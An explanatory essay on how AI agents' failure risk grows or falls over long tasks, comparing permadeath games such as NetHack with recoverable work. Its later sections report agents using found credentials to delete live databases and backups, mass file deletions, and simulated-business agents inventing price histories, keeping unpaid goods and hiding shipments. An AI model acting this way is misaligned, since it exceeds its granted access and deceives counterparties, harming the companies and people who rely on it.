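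Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is not far from the 0.32 that the constant-risk model predicts. The May 2026 figures fit less well. A 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR estimated 1.5 hours, with an upper bound of 2 hours 40 minutes. The constant-risk model could still be right if the true 50% horizon was about five hours, near the bottom of its range.

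### A curve that lets the risk change

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data in January 2026 with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last. It adds a shape value, k, to the constant-risk model:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. When k is 1, the risk per minute is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The risk rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1.

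Every model in Hamilton's analysis had a k below 1. Leading models had values between about 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a value of 0.37. The risk per minute ten hours into a task is about 40% of the risk one hour in if k is 0.6, and about 23% if k is 0.37.

The next table shows how much this matters for an imaginary worker with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Shape value k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
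|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (many AI models) | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 34 minutes | half a second | 31% |

A lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than 12 hours and lowers it on shorter ones. The second row is close to METR's 1.5-hour estimate for 80% success, which supports a falling risk. The half-second in the last row is absurdly short, because skilled people can clearly do some longer tasks 99% of the time. It comes from extrapolating the curve far beyond the data used to fit it.

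Ord changed his mind within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), he points out that a curve with an extra adjustable value always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have proved little. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He also notes that k had hardly changed between model generations. Progress had come from changes in λ, which lengthened the horizons at every success rate by the same factor. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon only average, and he was puzzled that the estimate was similar to other models'.

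### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two nearly agree around 50%, where the data are most informative, but the Weibull curve makes the 99% horizon, which matters most to a player with one life, only a twentieth as long. For the agent in the table's second row, a difference of that size would mean a 99% horizon of either 37 seconds or about 12 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

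More testing could settle the matter in principle, but METR says it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the answer. If 1% of the tasks can't be passed, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

The choice of curve also changes forecasts. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, constant risk implies a delay of a little under two years, while a k of 0.6 implies about three years.

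Some evidence also suggests that difficulty for AI does not rise smoothly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that passes 95% of 2-minute tasks would pass only 46% of 30-minute ones.

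### Two studies that report a rising risk

Khanal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hamilton's. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long they take a human. The average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% up to 30 minutes, 50.5% up to two hours and 52.1% beyond that.

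To test whether the risk of failure is constant at each step, Khanal and colleagues assumed that medium tasks have twice as many steps as short ones, and long tasks four times as many. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so at a constant risk it would have passed 33% of long ones, but it passed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo would have passed 28.6% of medium tasks, but it passed 12.1%. The researchers conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant risk would predict, which they attribute to agents staying confused once they become confused.

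Those two models are not typical of the ten. Under the same assumption, the published results show that eight of the models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on long tasks than constant risk predicts. The average prediction is about 46%, compared with the observed 50.5%. Measured by human time, the long tasks were also far more than four times as long as the short ones, and a larger multiple would lower the prediction further. The results fit a falling risk better than a rising one.

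In the study by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. They interpret this as a sign that one error leads to another. But a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so it seems more likely that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

Their results also show why the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent could fail on. Partial-credit scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while scores for document tasks barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls (commands an agent sends to other software), while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. An agent that gets each call right 97% of the time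 would finish a six-call task 83% of the time and a 20-call task 54% of the time.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) examines how accuracy changed within 10,664 individual runs by nine older models. The runs covered four kinds of artificial task in which a program can check every step, including keeping several account balances up to date and following a hidden chain in which each link reveals the next. In the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

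In some of these tasks, a single early mistake spoils every later answer, however well the model reasons afterwards, so accuracy can fall even if the risk of a first mistake stays constant. For example, if an agent has a 2% chance of making a new, permanent mistake at each step of a 30-step task, it will be correct on average on about 90% of the first ten steps and 60% of the last ten. The fall from 58% to 44% therefore shows that the models rarely recovered, but not whether they became more likely to make a first mistake.

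The hidden chain gives better evidence, because an agent has to get each link right to see the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with eight links and 13% of chains with 16. If the first eight links are equally hard in both, it completed the second eight only about 15% of the times it reached them. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, which implies 40% for the second eight. These are sharp increases in risk, but the published rates appear to come from about 15 attempts each, and two weaker models did better on 16 links than on eight. When Mittal compared success across all lengths, a constant risk fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

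These results don't describe the limits of current agents. The models tested include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win involved far more than 16 dependent steps.

### How the risk can fall between tasks and rise within a run

METR's results don't record when an agent went wrong, so the claim that risk declines as a task goes on is an inference from comparing different tasks. If the success rate drops only slightly between four-hour and eight-hour tasks, the Weibull curve implies that the second four hours are fairly safe. But the eight-hour tasks aren't longer versions of the four-hour ones, and nobody has observed how often agents fail in the second half of them.

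A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make that inference wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a 2% risk of failing in the first hour, 3% in the second, 4% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The other half are hard for it, with hourly risks of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The agent becomes less reliable every hour on every task. Yet its overall success rate is 74% on one-hour tasks, 59% on two-hour tasks, 50% on three-hour tasks and 45% on four-hour tasks. Anyone comparing those rates would conclude that the first hour carries a 26% risk and the fourth only 10%.

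Conversely, step accuracy can fall during a run without lowering the chance of finishing the task, if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes before the end. For example, a programmer's intermediate versions may fail many tests even though the final one passes.

So Hamilton's result and Mittal's don't contradict each other. To find out how the risk changes, a researcher would need to run the same agent on the same tasks many times and record when each run became unrecoverable.

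### When a model sees its own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) describes experiments in which every turn was equally hard, apart from the growing length of the conversation. The model had a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn it received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It had all the knowledge it needed and did not have to decide what to do next, so any failure came from carrying out simple instructions repeatedly.

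Accuracy still fell as the turns went by, even in models that were almost perfect at the start. The cause could have been the length of the conversation or the models' reaction to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the team planted varying shares of wrong answers in the history and tested accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any remaining drop had to come from length, and this drop was smaller in larger models. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, including in the larger models.

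The planted errors did not affect models trained to reason before answering, and these models could also do far more steps of the task in a single answer. GPT-5 completed over 1,000, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. These are 2025 models, so the figures don't indicate what an agent can do now.

The planted errors show how risk can rise within a run even if the task doesn't get harder, because a model that continues the pattern in front of it will also continue a pattern of mistakes. Cutting the history removes old mistakes, but it may also remove reasoning that the model still needs. Mittal found that success fell faster with the number of steps when models received only the current state and a window of recent turns than when they received the full history. Delivering all the operations in a single message made no clear difference to the rate of decline, so the number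 of dependent steps seemed to matter more than the length of the text. Khanal and colleagues found that adding a notepad didn't help any of their ten models on longer tasks and made some worse, partly because writing notes used up steps.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues cut the history much further when they had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi in 2025. A tower of 20 disks needs 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. They made each move a separate task, giving a model only the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The model never saw the rest of the game, so an earlier mistake or a long, muddled conversation couldn't affect it. Voting on each move removed most of the remaining errors.

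Voting needs only slightly more votes per move as the task gets longer. At 99% accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99% and takes just over four votes per move on average, or about 4.3 million in total. Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success.

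Each position in the puzzle has one right move, so the votes for it add up. In NetHack, several moves can be correct and split the vote. Suppose a character in trouble has four good ways to escape and one tempting bad one, and each good move gets 19% of the votes while the bad one gets 24%. The bad move is the most likely to win, although 76% of the votes are for moves that would have saved the character. Grouping similar moves before counting would help, but judging which moves are equivalent takes the same understanding of danger that the vote was supposed to provide.

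Each small job also needs a complete description of the position. A picture of the disks contains everything needed to choose the next move. A NetHack screen omits some of that information, so an agent that split the game into single-move jobs would still depend on its notes. The method suits the parts of a run that have one checkable answer, such as finding the shortest known route to the stairs, but ordinary code can already do those without a vote.

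## Which other long tasks forgive mistakes, and which do not?

Dying in NetHack ends the run, while failing one of METR's tasks lowers an agent's score. How much harm a mistake does depends mostly on how many decisions the task involves, how soon an error shows, and whether the agent can undo a step or try again. Undoing a step, like loading a save state, helps only if a good earlier version still exists.

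| Task | Decisions | Can the agent undo a step? | How soon an error shows | Can it try again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Tens of thousands of turns | No, though good play can repair many errors | At once, or thousands of turns later | Only from the start, in a new dungeon |
| Short roguelikes | Hundreds | No | Within the fight, or near the end of the run | From the start, but runs are short |
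| Pokémon | Thousands | Mostly, since defeat costs only time and money | Usually within the battle | Yes, the same battle |
| Minecraft | About 24,000 model calls in one win | Partly, since the character returns but its belongings may not | Seconds to hours | Yes, in the same world |
| Portal | 3,336 tool calls in one win | Yes, by reloading | Usually within the same puzzle | Yes, from a recent save |
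| Simulated businesses | A year of orders and prices | No, but later profits can cover a loss | Days to months | Yes, from the first day |
| Software work | A few to thousands of commands | Usually, with version control | Seconds if a test covers it, otherwise perhaps months | Usually |
| Live computer systems | One command can be enough | Only with a working backup | Often at once, but sometimes too late | Sometimes not |

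The counts use different units, so they allow only a rough comparison of length. Length is also a poor guide to how unforgiving a task is. Four Gemini agents beat Minecraft despite 605 deaths, but a single wrong command can destroy a company's database.

### Games in which failure costs time

In Pokémon, the player trains a team of creatures and fights other teams. If the whole team faints, the player loses some money and returns to a place to heal, but keeps the team and its experience. The agent can then train more and fight the same battle again.

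This also gives an agent time to improve its own tools. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24-hour runs. In one method, the agent rebuilt its harness during the game without restarting. Through about 80% of the benchmark, these harnesses were at least as efficient as one designed by an expert. Starting with a harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but agents that couldn't keep changing it did worse as the game got harder. In NetHack, a bad first harness may get the character killed before the agent can fix it.

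Portal is a puzzle game in which a player who dies reloads a recent save. GPT-6 Astra finished it in about 24 hours with 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game stayed paused while the model studied screenshots and its character's position, so slow thinking did no harm. Without saves, one fatal call would have ended the attempt, and Astra would have needed to keep such calls below about one in 4,800 for an even chance of finishing. The puzzles are also largely separate, so a clumsy solution to one doesn't weaken the player in the next.

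Being able to go back doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), language models played 25 text adventures from the 1980s, and the software saved the game after every step. The models could return to any earlier point, and their play improved notably. But as the game history grew long, they sometimes believed they had picked up an item when they hadn't. A model with that belief has no reason to go back for the item. The models in the study are now old, but a newer one would face the same problem whenever it held a false belief.

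### Minecraft and the loss of belongings

A Minecraft character drops everything it is carrying when it dies. The items disappear after five minutes, so the player has to get back before then to recover them.

In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe, one agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, the objects that open the way to the final boss. The team had needed more than six hours to bring home the first of the materials for them. Two agents told a teammate exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish, and the teammate collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. The team could recover from the death because it had an agent nearby and knew the deadline. An agent playing alone might have had to gather everything again.

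The agents also learned how to win from repeated deaths. The boss, a dragon, killed them 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, after several hours of attempts, one agent worked out that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The team destroyed the crystals and won about six hours later. A NetHack player can't die 69 times in one run, so it needs to learn about such a danger beforehand or from a safe distance.

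The agents even died on purpose. All four once jumped into the void within six minutes, because death would send them home and leave the dragon's area empty, which reset a dragon that had got stuck. This was sensible because their characters came back after death. In Minecraft's hardcore mode, death is final, and the same jump would have ended the run.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra suffered a worse setback in a 141-hour test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. According to Tom's Hardware, Astra had put all its valuable late-game items in one chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and the bed beside it, where Astra's character would have returned after a death. Astra only discovered the loss later, and then spent hours farming potatoes.

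The explosion wiped out much of Astra's progress, but it didn't put the run in a dead-end state, because Astra could have gathered more of the same materials elsewhere in the Minecraft world. Splitting the materials between two chests in different places would have limited the loss. Tom's Hardware describes the potato farming as a lapse in motivation. But a player who has lost everything needs food, and the farming alone can't show why Astra kept at it for so long.

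Astra got further in that test than any earlier model Vals AI had recorded, but other agents soon finished the game. Faldor and colleagues cite a run on 15 September in which one Claude Opus 5 agent, with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, killed the dragon. Their own agents had no such tools but played on Easy difficulty, where hunger can't kill, and the paper reports only one run.

### Balatro, where permadeath covers fewer decisions

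Balatro is a poker-based card game in which missing the target score in any round ends the run. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* describes a program by Jacopo Attolini that combines Astra with Python tools for calculation. The program won on what many players consider the hardest combination of settings, which allows one fewer hand per round.

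Attolini first wrote that the program beat the game "reliably", then withdrew the word in favor of "repeatedly". Without the number of losses, nobody can tell how reliably it wins.

A winning run has 24 rounds. If the player makes about ten choices per round, including purchases between rounds, the run has about 240 decisions. To have an even chance of surviving them all, the player can average no more than one fatal choice in about 350. For a NetHack game as long as Astra's, the limit for the same chance of survival was one fatal turn in 53,600.

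If only 200 decisions in the NetHack game are dangerous, the limit becomes one fatal choice in 289, and the gap nearly disappears. But a NetHack player still has to find those decisions among tens of thousands of routine ones, which a Balatro player doesn't have to do. Balatro shows the target score on the screen, and a program can calculate whether a hand will reach it. Long-term planning in Balatro is harder, because the harm from a poor purchase may not appear until several rounds later.

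Balatro runs are also much shorter. A person can play one in about an hour, while Astra's winning NetHack game probably took twelve days. A developer could therefore test a change to a Balatro program on hundreds of runs before a NetHack agent had finished a few.

### A simulated year in business

A business rarely fails because of one bad decision, but it can lose money for months without anyone knowing why. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance.

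Money works somewhat like hit points here. A $250 mistake on the first day takes half of the agent's funds, but at the end of the year it would take less than 2% of the $15,515 that GPT-6 Astra earned on average. An early loss also reduces later sales because it leaves less money for stock.

Astra led the September leaderboard, with results varying by about $1,074 either way. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second overall with $14,428, while Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

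The leading models' weaker runs seem to have made less money without going bankrupt. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the standard error, a common measure of uncertainty in an average, would be 25% of the average if the other four runs had earned equal amounts, and more if they hadn't. The standard deviation would be larger still. For the top five models on the September leaderboard, the reported variation was at most 19%. If that figure is a standard error or a standard deviation, none of those 25 runs ended with an empty account.

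In November, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. The model placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly. It also suspected that it was being tested and remembered details from a paper about the benchmark. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it correctly took the event for part of the test, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands. The report doesn't establish whether the model ordered cautiously because it suspected a test.

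With such caution, each small order is safe but costs a little more than it should, and the total extra cost becomes clear only after months. In NetHack, an agent this cautious might be more likely to survive, and the delay would not lower its score.

The simulation also leaves out some consequences that a real business would face. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real supplier could sue, warn other companies, or never trust the business again, but an agent that looks only at its bank balance has no reason to treat its dishonesty as irreversible.

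Andon Labs has also begun testing agents with real businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists several with few sales and small losses in December 2026. One, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. These results don't mean that agents that do well in the simulation would fail in reality, because the agents running real businesses also had to invent them and attract customers. But nobody can rerun the same month with the same customers to find out what a different decision would have earned.

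### Why most software errors are recoverable

Programmers have spent decades building ways to notice and undo mistakes. A test runs part of a program and checks the result, so an error can show within seconds. Version control stores earlier versions of the code, so a programmer can return to the last one that worked. Backups do the same for data stored outside the code, such as customer records.

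These tools cover different failures. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors during a project. If tests catch 90% of them and a human reviewer catches half of the rest, two errors remain. If one of these causes trouble later, a programmer can restore the earlier code, then look for the cause. The project can still succeed after 40 errors, whereas a game in which every error is fatal would have ended at the first.

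A backup helps only if someone notices the error before the last good copy is deleted. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and an agent deletes some rarely used records. If nobody notices within those 30 days, every remaining backup is missing those records too. Damage that goes unnoticed for weeks can therefore be worse than a crash, which people notice at once, while they still have recent copies.

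Version control can't restore files that were never stored in it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that an agent given that simple job deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The damage it could do was limited by which files it had the power to delete, not by how harmless its task was.

Some actions in software work also have effects outside the code. A programmer can delete a password from a public page, but can't erase the copies that strangers have made. The company can replace the password to block further access, but that doesn't undo any theft that has already happened. An agent can apologise for emailing the wrong customer, but the customer has still read the email.

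### When agents destroyed live data

*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an accident at the startup PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent running on Claude Opus was doing a routine task when it found a credential in the company's code. It used the credential to access the live database, then deleted the database and the backups.

The founder, Jer Crane, reported that three months of customer data had vanished in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that Crane held the Cursor coding tool and Claude Opus partly responsible, but many people online disagreed. Both sides have a point, since the agent shouldn't have used a key it happened to find, but the company had left such a powerful key where an agent could read it.

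The damage would have been limited if the agent's credentials hadn't allowed it to delete live data, or if the company had kept a backup that those credentials couldn't reach. As in the invented NetHack game, the last good chance to prevent the loss came well before the fatal move, and nobody had time to stop the deletion once it began.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a second case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. The agent had unrestricted rights, so nothing outside the model checked whether it had the right database.

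Asking an agent to check its command again may not prevent this kind of accident, because the command could be correct for the test database the agent thinks it is using. Separate credentials for the two databases would have worked better, since the agent's key would have failed on the live one whatever the agent believed.

Agents can also do a lot of damage before a person can react. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. At that rate, a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files, so actions this fast have to be checked before the command runs.

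Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but it doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed safely, so it can't give a rate. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells data security.

A backup can prevent more permanent data loss than a large improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent gives five commands a day that could destroy live data, and gets 99.9% of them right. Over 250 working days, it has about a 29% chance of destroying nothing. If a separate backup works 99% of the time, the chance of a year without permanent loss rises to almost 99%. To match that without a backup, the agent would have to make a hundred times fewer mistakes. But this holds only if the backup fails independently of the agent, which wasn't the case at PocketOS, where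 the agent deleted both the live data and the backup.

### How closely do permadeath games resemble real work?

One argument that NetHack resembles work such as coding is that both can require long periods of careful routine, with a few dangerous moments that look like the rest. An agent has to remember when it last prayed in NetHack, or which database it is connected to when coding. A model that often overlooks facts in its own notes while playing NetHack will probably do so in other tasks too.

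Permadeath in NetHack also penalises an agent for finding out what an action does by taking it, a habit that ordinary tests may encourage. In many coding tests, an agent can try a command, read the error message and try something else. That is usually the quickest way to work, and it does no harm in a disposable copy of a system. On a live database, however, the first attempt may delete the data.

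The counterargument is that people can repair much of their real work. An employee can restore a file, ask a colleague for help, or admit a mistake and redo the job. NetHack allows some repair while the character is alive, but it doesn't test how well an agent resumes a project after losing most of it. Minecraft tests that better, as Astra's destroyed chest showed. A model could recover very well from ordinary failures and still lose most of its NetHack games.

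Unlike a NetHack player, a company can make backups and disable the most dangerous commands, and it usually should do both before looking for a more careful agent. An agent that has learned extreme caution from permadeath might also be slow at work where nearly everything is reversible. If it gives 1,000 commands a day and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take almost three hours. Approving only the five commands that could destroy data would take less than a minute.

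Someone has to know which few actions on a company's systems can't be undone, and NetHack gives no practice at this. Its source code contains the rules for every death, but company systems have no equivalent. The same delete command may be harmless in one folder and permanent in another, depending on whether a backup ran last night. The damage from a mistake also varies, from a few minutes of lost work to the loss of the business, while a NetHack death always ends just one run.

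A NetHack win rate would greatly understate how useful an agent is for everyday work, where mistakes can usually be repaired. The game is more like the work of an agent with broad access to live systems, but even there, a win doesn't show that the agent can find dangers nobody has listed. Testing that skill would take a realistic copy of a company's systems, with a few irreversible actions hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers could count how often the agent checked for a backup before deleting anything, and restore the copy after each run without telling the agent they would.
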